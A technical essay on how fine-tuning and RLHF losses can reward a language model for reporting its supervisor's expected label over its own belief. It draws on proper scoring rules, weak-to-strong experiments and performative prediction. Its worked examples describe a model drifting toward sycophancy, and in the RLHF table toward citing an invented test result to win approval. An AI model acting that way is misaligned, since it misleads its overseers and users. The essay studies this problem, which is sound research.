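# Which training losses reward a model for reporting beliefs that differ from its supervisor's

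## Beliefs, labels and scoring rules

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word. Developers usually build one in two stages. In pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model predicts a very large body of text well. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the same parameters further on a smaller set of examples of what they want from the model, such as statements that somebody has marked true or false. The loss is a number that measures how badly the model did on an example, and training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss.

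The supervisor is the person or model that supplies the labels. A model that knows more than its supervisor can reach a low loss either by answering as well as it can or by predicting what the supervisor will say. On most questions both approaches give the same answer. They give different answers when the model can predict that the supervisor will make a mistake, and the choice of loss then matters. The theory of proper scoring rules, which grew out of attempts to get weather forecasters to report what they believed, gives a way to work out which answer a given loss favours.

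Throughout, suppose a model and a supervisor look at a short piece of code and consider the statement "this code gives the right result when its input is empty". The model's belief, p, is a 0.9 probability that the statement is true. But the code contains an odd-looking line that hasty readers mistake for a bug, and the supervisor reads hastily, so the model gives only a 0.2 probability that the supervisor will label the statement true. Call this label forecast s. The model must also output a probability q, its report, which the loss scores. Which q does the loss reward, meaning which q has the lowest expected loss?

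A model can coherently hold p = 0.9 and s = 0.2 together because they are probabilities of different events. Reporting 0.9 states the belief, while reporting 0.2 is imitation, because it gives the label forecast instead. Some losses favour neither number. The label forecast can be as low as 0.2 only because the model can foresee the supervisor's error from the question itself. If the supervisor always knew the right answer but ticked the wrong box at random on one statement in ten, the label forecast would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is a little closer to one half than the belief but on the same side of it.

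### Honesty, truthfulness and belief

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) defines honesty as reporting what the model believes to be true, and truthfulness as reporting what is true. A model that gives a statement a 0.9 probability of being true is honest if it reports 0.9, even if the statement is false. A model can also be dishonest but right, if it doubts a statement but says "true" because it predicts that the supervisor will accept it, and the statement happens to be true.

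Honesty and accuracy are easy to confuse in measurement. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, separated them by asking models about a fact in neutral terms, then asking again in a setting that gave them a reason to lie, such as drafting a press statement. They measured honesty by comparing the two answers, and accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the facts. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). Those models are now old and the figures may not hold for newer ones, but a test that only compares answers with facts still cannot show whether a model believes its false answers. Ren and colleagues' definition of lying also requires an intent to make the listener believe the falsehood. Fine-tuning might teach a model to imitate labels without giving it any intent to mislead, and its reports would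 still differ from its beliefs.

All of this assumes that the model has a belief to report. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that honesty has no operational definition where researchers cannot tell what, if anything, a model assesses to be true.

The classic way to define a person's degree of belief is through bets. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) applies this idea, which it takes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, to models. It defines a model's degree of belief in an answer as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is correct. The model in the example would value a contract on the code at 90 cents and a contract on the supervisor's label at 20 cents. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object that one can offer a model bets but cannot pay it,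 and that it is unclear whether it would care about the money. They propose looking inside the model instead, for a representation of truth that meets four conditions: it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects, and used by the model in producing its output.

Their objection applies more to questioning a model than to training one. Fine-tuning adjusts the parameters to lower the loss whether or not the model cares about anything, so a scoring rule can shape a model's reports without motivating it. For the same reason, a low loss doesn't prove that the number the model reports is a belief.

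A behavioural definition of belief is less demanding. Ren and colleagues define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when it is not under pressure. They asked a neutral question three times, added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions, and recorded "no belief" when the answers conflicted. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat consistency as a matter of degree. They gave each model 16 different prompts about each of 500 cases in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred one number per case, the supposed belief, and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions put the held-out answers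 in the right order in roughly 80 to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Representing the belief with two numbers instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions, and the probabilities that models stated outright were fairly good measurements of the inferred belief.

Some doubts about whether language models have beliefs are philosophical. A common argument is that a language model only predicts sequences of words, so it cannot really know anything. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for reproduction, yet people still track the truth, at least in some domains. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that not every state that represents the world is a belief, because imagining also represents the world, and only belief has truth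 as its standard of correctness. Other doubts are empirical. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites work by Freedman and Toni which suggests that models cannot report their confidence in a way that satisfies the basic axioms of probability.

Here p means the probability that the model itself gives to the statement being true, as measured by its best elicited prediction. The example tolerates a good deal of error in that measurement. If p is off by 0.1, there is still a large gap between 0.9 and 0.2. If a weak model's answers contradict one another from prompt to prompt, there may be no p to measure, and it makes little sense to ask which loss would reward reporting it. Capable models can present a different problem. Once fine-tuning has taught a model to forecast labels, it may also answer a neutral question with its label forecast, s, and do so very consistently. Consistent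 answers show that the model is reporting a single probability, but not whether it is the probability that the statement is true or the probability that the supervisor will label it true.

### Proper scoring rules

Glenn Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, where the trouble was that forecasters could study the scoring system more easily than the weather. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, called this "hedging" or "playing the system" and proposed a score that would give forecasters no reason to do it: the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened. In a sample of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, the forecaster scored 0.19. Somebody who knew only the overall frequency and said "30%" every time would have scored 0.42. (Lower is better. Brier added up the squares for rain and for no rain, which makes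 these figures twice what the usual modern form would give.)

The logarithmic score goes back at least to I. J. Good in 1952. In 1956, John McCarthy stated the general condition that such scores meet. McCarthy (1981) recalled in a letter that the first problem was to find a rule for paying a weatherman under which he would reveal his "actual subjective probabilities". Leonard Savage used such rules in 1971 as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) is the standard modern treatment and extends the theory from simple events to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

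Let y be 1 if the scored event happens and 0 if it does not, and let L(q, y) be the loss for reporting q. A forecaster who gives the event probability π expects a loss of

π · L(q, 1) + (1 − π) · L(q, 0).

The loss is a proper scoring rule if, for every π, reporting q = π minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected loss. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards to maximise. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) treats them as losses to minimise, which suits training better.

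Three losses are enough to show the difference. The Brier score, in its one-probability form, is (q − y)². Log loss is −ln q if the event happens and −ln(1 − q) if it does not. Absolute error is |q − y|. For a forecaster whose belief is 0.7, the expected losses are as follows:

| Report q | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
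| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 |

The first two columns reach their minimum at 0.7. The expected Brier score, 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², equals 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², so reporting q instead of 0.7 adds (q − 0.7)² to an unavoidable loss of 0.21. Under log loss, the added loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the forecaster's belief and report, which becomes infinite if the forecaster reports certainty while still having some doubt.

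If a forecaster believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and reports q, the expected absolute error is 0.7 − 0.4q, which is lowest at q = 1. A forecaster who is 70% sure therefore does best by reporting certainty, and one who is 30% sure does best by reporting zero. This makes absolute error an improper scoring rule. Plain accuracy depends only on whether the report falls on the correct side of 0.5, so a forecaster with a belief of 0.7 does equally well by reporting 0.51, 0.7 or 0.99. Accuracy is proper because the honest report is among the best, but it is not strictly proper because other reports do just as well.

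McCarthy and Savage found what all proper rules have in common, and Gneiting and Raftery give the rigorous version. For a fixed report q, the expected loss plotted against the forecaster's belief π is a straight line. For honest forecasters, who report q = π, the expected loss traces a curve as π runs from 0 to 1. Under the Brier score this curve is π(1 − π), an arch that peaks at one half. Each report's line touches the arch where the belief equals that report and lies above it everywhere else, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss at every belief. Any curve that bends downwards in this way generates a strictly proper rule, so there are infinitely many such rules. They all make the honest report the best one, but they differ in how heavily they penalize a given departure from it.

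### When the scored event is a label

The theory leaves open which event the loss scores. Brier's forecasters were scored on rain, which does not depend on anyone's opinion, whereas a model in fine-tuning is scored on the supervisor's label. The usual fine-tuning loss, cross-entropy, is log loss applied to labels. On a true-or-false question, the model puts some probability q on the answer "true", and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it put on the supervisor's answer. Waghmare and Ziegel note that minimising log loss is the same as the maximum likelihood method of classical statistics. They also state that the average of a strictly proper loss over many different questions is lowest when the report on each question equals the probability of the scored outcome given that question. If the outcome is the supervisor's label, that probability is what s forecasts, as the next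 section explains.

A hard label is true or false, while a soft label is the supervisor's own probability. A supervisor who is 70% sure that a statement is true would give it the hard label "true" or the soft label 0.7. With a soft label t, cross-entropy becomes −t ln q − (1 − t) ln(1 − q). For t = 0.7, this gives the same values as the log-loss column in the table above, with the minimum at 0.7, but 0.7 is now the supervisor's confidence, not the model's. Losses like this, which depend only on the report and the supervisor's label for each question, are called pointwise losses.

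The choice of event matters just as much for calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Brier's paper includes an early calibration check on 85 forecasts. When forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained half the time.

| Report q | Statements | Actually true | Labelled true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 40 |
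| 0.9 | 100 | 90 | 70 |

These reports are perfectly calibrated to the truth but poorly calibrated to the labels, so someone who checked them only against the labels would conclude that the model was overconfident at high probabilities. Calling a model "well calibrated" is therefore incomplete without specifying the outcome its reports are compared with.

Calibration is also a weaker property than a low proper loss. Half of the 300 statements are true, so a model that always answered 0.5 would also be perfectly calibrated to the truth, but its answers would be useless for telling true statements from false ones. Its Brier score against the truth would be 0.25, while the reports in the table score about 0.14. The difference comes from sharpness, Gneiting and Raftery's term for how concentrated forecasts are away from the middle. A proper loss rewards sharpness only as far as the forecaster's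 information supports it.

### Weak models in the supervisor's place

Whether trained models do end up reporting s is an empirical question. It is hard to study with human supervisors because, on questions that people cannot judge, nobody can tell whether the model or the supervisor was right. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI avoided this problem with a three-step experiment in which a small model acts as the supervisor on tasks with known answers.

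1. They fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels and have it label a fresh set of examples. Its accuracy is the weak performance.
2. They fine-tune a much larger pretrained model on those weak labels. The accuracy of this strong student is the weak-to-strong performance.
3. They fine-tune the large model on true labels instead. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model knows about the task.

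Weak-to-strong generalization is the case in which the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor whose labels trained it. To say by how much, Burns and colleagues define the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak).

If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has made up 12 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.4. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers, mistakes included, would have a PGR of 0, and one that matched the ceiling would have a PGR of 1.

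The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute. The tasks were chess puzzles, predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, and 22 language benchmarks, which the researchers recast as yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. They used true labels only to create the weak supervisor, set the performance ceiling and score the results. A real supervisor of a superhuman model would not have true labels for any of these.

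PGR measures accuracy, so it is only indirect evidence about honesty. The experiment does not elicit p. It uses the ceiling instead, assuming that the answers of a model trained on true labels will reflect what it knows. A high PGR means that the student's answers follow the truth much more closely than its supervisor's did, as one would expect if the student reported its beliefs. But PGR does not measure how the student treats the particular supervisor mistakes it could have foreseen.

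Burns and colleagues themselves raise a related problem, which they call imitation saliency. A large model may have learned little about how a small model goes wrong, whereas future models will probably have detailed representations of human behaviour, including human error. In the example's terms, the student's label forecast s may have been little more than a less precise copy of p. A model that can tell exactly which line of code will fool a hasty reader would have an s distinct from its p. The researchers also point out that pretraining text already contains much human-level work on such tasks, which may make the large model's knowledge easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge would be. Both differences make good results more likely in these experiments than they would be with future models.

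## What a proper loss rewards when the answer key is the supervisor's label

When a developer fine-tunes a model on a supervisor's labels with log loss or the Brier score, the report with the lowest expected loss is the label forecast. In the code example that is 0.2, even though the model gives the statement a 0.9 probability of being true. The argument has three premises:

1. A strictly proper loss has its lowest expected value when the report equals the probability of the event that the loss scores.
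2. In fine-tuning on a supervisor's labels, that event is the supervisor labelling the statement true.
3. The model gives that event the probability s.

It follows that s is the best report and that every other report, including p, has a higher expected loss.

Premise 1 is the definition of strict properness. Premise 2 holds because the formula for the loss contains only the report and the label, so the loss is the same whether or not the label is correct. This is easy to overlook because developers often score the model as if every label were true. *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, concludes that if the training data contain predictable errors, a model that games the loss gets a lower loss than one that answers honestly.

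Premise 3 is missing a step. Training lowers the average loss over the labels the supervisor actually gave, whatever the model expects, so the report that minimises the loss depends on how often the supervisor labels statements of this kind true. If the model can recognise code with the odd-looking line, and the supervisor labels 20% of the statements about such code true, then the average loss on them is lowest when the model reports 0.2. The label forecast is the model's estimate of that frequency.

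There is some evidence that log loss pulls a model's reports towards observed frequencies. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that a poorly calibrated model could easily lower its loss. If it is 70% confident on a set of questions and right on 60% of them, it could do so by lowering its confidence on that set. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and found that pretrained models were reliably well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. By the same reasoning, a model that reported 0.9 on code with the odd-looking line could lower its loss substantially with a simple change. The reasoning covers only changes that the model can easily learn to make, so it applies to supervisor errors with a recognisable pattern.

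### The cost of reporting the belief

With s = 0.2, the expected Brier score of a report q is

0.2(1 − q)² + 0.8q² = 0.16 + (q − 0.2)².

A model's expected loss is 0.16 if it reports the label forecast and 0.65 if it reports its belief. The difference of 0.49 is (0.9 − 0.2)², the squared distance between the belief and the label forecast.

Under log loss the two figures are 0.50 and 1.86, a difference of about 1.36 nats (the unit of information when logarithms are natural). This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the label forecast and the report:

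KL(s‖q) = s ln(s/q) + (1 − s) ln((1 − s)/(1 − q)).

Nearly all of the penalty comes from cases the supervisor labels "false", because a model that reports 0.9 gives that label a probability of only 0.1.

The size of the effect on training depends on how common such questions are. If one question in twenty has an error this predictable, honest reporting raises the average log loss by about 0.07 nats. The incentive to imitate the supervisor is then weak on average, but it is just as strong on the questions where the model's belief differs from its forecast of the label.

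The squared distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence are two cases of one general formula. Let H(π) be the expected loss of a forecaster who gives the event probability π and reports it honestly. For the Brier score this is the arch π(1 − π) from the previous section. The Savage representation recovers the whole loss from the arch:

L(q, 1) = H(q) + (1 − q)H′(q) and L(q, 0) = H(q) − qH′(q),

where H′ is the slope. In other words, draw the tangent at q and read off its height at the two ends. The right end gives the loss if the event happens and the left end gives the loss if it does not. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends this as perhaps the best way to think about proper scoring rules. (It treats scores as rewards, so its curve bends the other way.)

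The extra expected loss from reporting q when the event has probability s is the vertical gap at s between the tangent and the arch:

D(s, q) = H(q) + (s − q)H′(q) − H(s).

This gap is a Bregman divergence. In the example, the Brier arch has height 0.09 and slope −0.8 at the report of 0.9. At 0.2, the tangent from that point has height 0.09 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.65 and the arch has height 0.16, so the gap is again 0.49. According to *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026), a differentiable scoring rule is strictly proper exactly when its excess loss is a Bregman divergence. For a strictly proper rule, this divergence is zero only when the two probabilities are equal, so every such rule penalizes honest reporting whenever the supervisor's error is predictable.

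The penalty for reporting something other than the label forecast need not be symmetric. Under log loss, a model that reports 0.2 when the label forecast is 0.9 has an expected penalty of 1.15 nats, while one that reports 0.9 when the forecast is 0.2 has an expected penalty of 1.36. Gneiting and Raftery explain Savage's result that the squared difference is the only symmetric penalty, apart from rescaling.

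A theorem by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, shows whether a developer could choose a proper loss that penalizes honesty very little. Suppose someone uses the code only if the report is above some threshold c. They incur a penalty of c if they use it and the label turns out to be "false", and a penalty of 1 − c if they don't use it and the label turns out to be "true". Under mild conditions, every proper loss is a weighted sum of these penalties over all thresholds, up to a term that the report cannot affect. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while log loss gives more weight to thresholds the closer they are to 0 or 1.

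Reports of 0.2 and 0.9 lead to different decisions only at thresholds between them. At each such threshold c, the expected loss is c − 0.2 higher for 0.9 than for 0.2. A developer can reduce the penalty for honestly reporting 0.9 by putting little weight on that range. If the range has no weight, the two reports tie and the loss is no longer strictly proper. But weights cannot be negative, so no proper loss gives 0.9 a lower expected loss than 0.2.

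### Every loss computed from the report and the label

Improper losses do not help either. Take any pointwise loss L, proper or not. With hard labels, its expected value is

s · L(q, 1) + (1 − s) · L(q, 0).

The belief p does not appear in it. Whatever report minimises this expression, it depends on the question only through s.

Suppose the model sees two pieces of code. The first is the one with the odd-looking line: the model is 90% sure that it works, but a hasty supervisor will probably reject it, so s = 0.2. The second probably is broken. The model gives it a 0.2 chance of working, and a careful supervisor will label it correctly, so s = 0.2 again. Every report has the same expected loss on both questions:

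| Report q | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error | Error rate after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.86 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

The model's forecast of the supervisor's label, s, is the same for both questions, so a pointwise loss that made 0.9 the best report on the first would also make it the best report on the second, where the model believes 0.2. Applying the Brier score to the opposite of each label, for instance, rewards disagreement with the supervisor. The best report is then 1 − s, or 0.8, which is close to the model's belief about the first piece of code and far from its belief about the second. To reward the right answer on both, the loss would need information that distinguishes the mistaken supervisor from the correct one.

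With hard labels, absolute error and accuracy in effect round the model's forecast of the supervisor's label to the more likely label, as they would any other probability. This discards the supervisor's uncertainty. When the forecast and the model's own belief fall on opposite sides of one half, the report stays on the forecast's side.

Generalized cross-entropy, which researchers designed for noisy labels, has a setting that moves it gradually from log loss to absolute error. Halfway along, the best report for a label forecast of 0.2 is about 0.06, so the loss rewards a model for overstating its confidence in the supervisor's likely label, but not for favoring a different one. Burns and colleagues tried this loss on their weak model's labels and found no improvement over ordinary cross-entropy. This was one experiment with one kind of supervisor, but the result is what one would expect if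 the weak model's errors were predictable.

Soft labels change the details slightly, but the best report is still some summary of the supervisor's labels. Under cross-entropy it is the soft label t itself. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, study training with the reversed divergence, KL(q‖t), which is also lowest at q = t if the model can produce it. When the supervisor's probability varies unpredictably on a given question, the Brier score and cross-entropy reward reporting its average, because losses of the Bregman form reward forecasting a mean. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) notes that the probability of a yes-or-no event is itself the mean of a variable equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Absolute error rewards reporting the median soft label, so it rewards rounding only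 when the labels are hard.

Property elicitation is the general theory of such summaries. *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates* (2022) defines a property as a map from label distributions to reports. A loss elicits a property if, for every label distribution, the property gives the reports that minimise the expected loss. The Brier score elicits the mean, and accuracy elicits the mode, or most likely label.

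Much of the theory concerns which properties some loss can elicit. *Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (2015) gives a well-known necessary condition: if two distributions have the same value of the property, every mixture of them must have that value too. The variance fails this test. A label certain to be "true" and a label certain to be "false" both have zero variance, but an even mixture of the two has a variance of 0.25. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) credits earlier work, including that of Lambert, Pennock and Shoham (2008), with using this condition to rule out the variance and related measures.

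The variance is a property of the label distribution, but the model's belief about the truth is not, since the two pieces of code have the same distribution of labels and different beliefs. No loss elicits the variance of a hard label directly, but a developer can elicit s and calculate the variance as s(1 − s). The developer can calculate p from s only if they know how the supervisor's labels depend on the truth.

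### Random noise and predictable errors

A proper loss can still reward a report that differs from an individual label. Take again the supervisor who slips at random on one statement in ten, for whom s is 0.82. Suppose the supervisor slips on this statement and labels it false. A report of 0 would have had the lowest loss on that example, but the model cannot foresee the slip, and over many such statements a report of 0.82 gives the lowest average loss.

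This is enough to make a student more accurate than its supervisor. If the supervisor's only errors are random mistakes on 10% of statements, a student that knows all the answers minimizes its expected loss by reporting 0.9 for true statements and 0.1 for false ones. Rounding those reports gives the right answer every time, while the supervisor is right 90% of the time. The student's advantage comes from averaging out noise, so better accuracy alone does not show that the loss rewarded an independent view.

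Random label noise also adds very little to an honest model's loss. Reporting 0.9 instead of 0.82 raises the expected Brier score by 0.0064, compared with 0.49 in the hasty-reader case.

When the error rate is the same for true and false statements, the truth is easy to recover. If the supervisor gives the wrong label with probability e, then

s = e + (1 − 2e)p, so p = (s − e)/(1 − 2e).

With e = 0.1, a label forecast of 0.82 corresponds to a belief of 0.9. If e is below one half, s and p lie on the same side of one half, so someone who only wants a true-or-false answer does not need to know the value of e. This is why a loss that rounds can work well on randomly corrupted labels. If e is exactly one half, s is 0.5 for every statement and the labels are useless.

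Real supervisors may err more often in one direction. Let e₁ be the chance that they label a true statement false and e₀ the chance that they label a false statement true. Then

s = e₀ + (1 − e₁ − e₀)p.

*Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) shows that such a label carries information about the truth if and only if e₁ + e₀ ≠ 1. Even when the label is informative, rounding the model's forecast of it to "true" or "false" can contradict the model's belief. If a supervisor rejects 40% of working code and never passes broken code, a model that is 80% sure some code works does best to report s = 0.48, which rounds to "false". Dividing s by 0.6 recovers the belief, but only somebody who knows the error rates can do this.

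In the worst case, the supervisor's labels on some kind of question carry no information about the truth, even if the supervisor is reliable on almost everything else. Suppose the hasty supervisor reacts only to the odd-looking line and marks code containing it as faulty 80% of the time, whether or not the code works. Then e₁ is 0.8, e₀ is 0.2, and s is 0.2 whatever the model believes, so the model's belief can't be recovered from s.

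More labels would not solve the problem. If ten independent readers label each statement, averaging their answers removes most of the random errors. But if 80% of readers mistake a true statement for a false one, the average will be near 0.2 (counting "true" as 1 and "false" as 0), and the majority label will nearly always be "false". Extra labels therefore make the supervisors' shared mistake easier for the model to learn.

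Burns and colleagues tested the distinction in a simple setting. They took a language model's internal features for a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them. Each weak supervisor could use only some of the features, while the student could use them all, so it was able to copy the supervisor perfectly. They then compared three sets of labels:

- When the labels came straight from the weak classifier, the student improved little on it, and agreed with it more often than the supervisor was right, which means that it had copied some of its errors.
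- When the researchers instead flipped true labels at random, keeping the error rate the same, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
- When they added random flips to the weak classifier's labels, the student ended up about as accurate as the weak classifier had been before the flips.

The last result fits the theory particularly well, because the student removed the noise and kept the predictable errors. The experiment is small, and linear classifiers are much simpler than fine-tuned language models. But the labels in the first two comparisons had the same accuracy, so the difference between those comparisons must come from the kind of error.

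### What the argument assumes

The argument describes the report that would minimise the expected loss. Several conditions have to hold before a trained model will actually produce it.

Burns and colleagues say that fitting the weak labels with infinite data should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, a post on the same problem, makes a stronger claim. It says that if developers keep collecting data and do nothing about the mistakes in it, training will converge on predicting the labels, no matter how strongly the learning process favours honest answers at the start.

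A rough calculation shows how quickly training could come to favour label forecasting over honesty. Imagine an ideal learner that weighs these two hypotheses about how to answer by their initial odds and by how well they fit the labels. Each question like the one about the code raises the log odds of label forecasting by 1.36 nats on average, so ten of them multiply the odds by about 800,000. Even if the initial odds favoured honesty by 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to one (1,000 bits), about 510 such questions would cancel that advantage. Real training is not an ideal learner, and a developer may have far fewer than 510 labels that share one recognisable mistake. Stopping training early can also make this shift less likely, since the model may learn the task before it learns the supervisor's errors.

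The model must also be able to represent s, which takes some knowledge of what fools the supervisor. Burns and colleagues made this trivially easy by adding the weak model's verdict to every prompt (for example, "I think this is incorrect") and asking the student for its own opinion. The average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, which supports their concern about imitation saliency. Restricting what the student can fit is meant to relax this condition, so that the student can express the truth but not the supervisor's mistakes.

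The training questions must also include some that the supervisor gets predictably wrong. If developers use only questions that the supervisor answers reliably, p and s nearly coincide, and an honest model and an imitator receive nearly the same loss. The model's behaviour on harder questions then depends on how it generalises.

The argument also assumes that the label is fixed before the model reports. If the supervisor reads the model's answer first, the answer can change the label, for better or worse. A note explaining that the odd-looking line is harmless might raise the chance of a "true" label from 0.2 to 0.9, and a persuasive false explanation might do the same for broken code. Rewards that a supervisor gives after reading the answer don't meet this condition.

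Finally, the loss must use no information about the question except the label. Several changes to the loss relax this condition. Correcting it for known error rates adds information about how the supervisor errs. Adding a term that reinforces the model's own predictions lets the model's initial view of a question affect the target. Scoring the model against other models' answers brings in reports that may not share the supervisor's mistakes.

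## Rewards given after the supervisor has read the answer

Much of the training that turns a language model into an assistant has no fixed set of correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scores come from human judgements. Human scoring is slow and expensive, so developers usually ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model (the reward model) to predict their preferences, and use it to score the answers.

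The label is now a verdict on the answer itself, which gives the model some influence over it. Let a(x, y) be the probability that the supervisor approves answer y to question x, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives that answer. If each approval earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

Σ π(y|x) · a(x, y), summed over all possible answers.

This is a weighted average of approval rates, so the model maximizes it by always giving the answer with the highest approval rate. That answer is the one the supervisor finds most convincing, and its truth matters only as far as it affects approval. With fixed labels, by contrast, a proper loss rewards the model for reporting its forecast of the label.

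Suppose somebody asks whether the code from the earlier example works on an empty input, and the hasty reader judges the reply. The model is 90% sure that it does work. It can answer plainly or add an argument:

| Answer | Approval rate | Share before training | Share at β = 5 | Share at β = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It works" | 20% | 50% | 6% | 0% |
| "It works", explaining why the odd line is harmless | 60% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
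| "It fails" | 80% | 25% | 58% | 3% |
| "It fails", citing an invented test result | 90% | 5% | 19% | 97% |

The last two columns allow for a penalty that developers usually add to stop the model drifting too far from its starting behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the standard version, in which the best policy is proportional to

π₀(y|x) · exp(β · r(x, y)).

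Here π₀ is the starting policy, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly training favours high rewards. Before training, the model in the table gives the true answer 70% of the time. This falls to 23% at β = 5, and at β = 50 the model nearly always invents a test result.

If the explanation of the odd line convinced 95% of readers instead of 60%, it would win at high β. Honesty can also win if the supervisor runs the code on a fraction c of questions and, on those, approves only the correct answer. By the model's estimate, the explained "it works" then wins approval with probability 0.9c + 0.6(1 − c), and the invented test result with probability 0.1c + 0.9(1 − c). The honest answer does better once c exceeds 3/11, or about 27%. If the model were only 60% sure that the code works, instead of 90%, c would need to exceed 60%. The model's belief now affects which answer is more likely to be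 approved, because checking makes approval depend on the truth.

### When a report changes its own label

A developer might instead ask for a probability and score it with a proper loss. But the usual guarantee, that reporting its true belief minimizes the model's expected loss, no longer holds if the supervisor sees the probability before choosing a label. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event.

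Predictions that affect what they predict are called performative. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, model this effect with a function f, where f(q) is the probability the forecaster gives the event after reporting q. A report is a fixed point if f(q) = q, meaning it matches the forecaster's belief once its effect is taken into account. They treat fixed points as the standard of honesty.

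Suppose the hasty reader sees the model's report and moves slightly towards it, so that the probability of a "true" label is

f(q) = 0.15 + 0.25q.

The only fixed point is 0.2. But the expected Brier score of a report q is

f(q)(1 − q)² + (1 − f(q))q² = 0.15 − 0.05q + 0.5q²,

which is lowest at q = 0.05. The probability of a "true" label is then about 0.16, so the best report is wrong even as a forecast of the label. It scores 0.149, against 0.160 for the accurate report of 0.2.

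The reason is that the expected score is the sum of two terms, (q − f(q))² for inaccuracy and f(q)(1 − f(q)) for the uncertainty of the label. By reporting 0.05, the model accepts some inaccuracy in return for a more predictable label. For a linear f with slope α below one half and fixed point q*, the best report differs from the fixed point by

α(q* − ½)/(1 − 2α),

unless this would take it below 0 or above 1. Influence of this kind therefore rewards exaggeration away from one half. A fixed point of 0.7 with the same slope gives a best report of 0.8. If the supervisor simply adopts whatever probability the model gives, every report is a fixed point, and the model gets a perfect expected score by reporting either 0 or 1.

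Oesterheld and colleagues show that the problem is general. They assume that the forecaster knows f and accounts for its own influence, while the person choosing the scoring rule does not know f. For any strictly proper rule, some f has a single fixed point that is not the best report. If the rule is smooth and f is drawn at random from a suitably smooth distribution, then with probability one no report strictly between the extremes is both optimal and a fixed point. In simulations with five possible outcomes and 948 random linear influences, the average Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

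For yes-or-no questions, proper rules can make this error as small as one likes if the forecaster's influence is bounded. But these rules must penalize the same small error vastly more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) had already shown that proper rules can reward manipulation, and proposed a class of rules that avoids this in a model with audits.

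The report a model learns to give also depends on how the developer trains it. Suppose the developer collects labels on the current model's reports, trains the next version to predict those labels as if they were fixed, and repeats. If the first version reports 0.9, later versions would report about 0.38, 0.24 and 0.21, approaching the fixed point of 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that procedures like this lead to fixed points under suitable conditions. Reinforcement learning on the final score instead counts the report's effect on the label, so it favours 0.05. Both 0.2 and 0.05 are far from the model's belief of 0.9, because even a perfectly accurate fixed point is only a forecast of the label.

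### Sycophancy and persuasion

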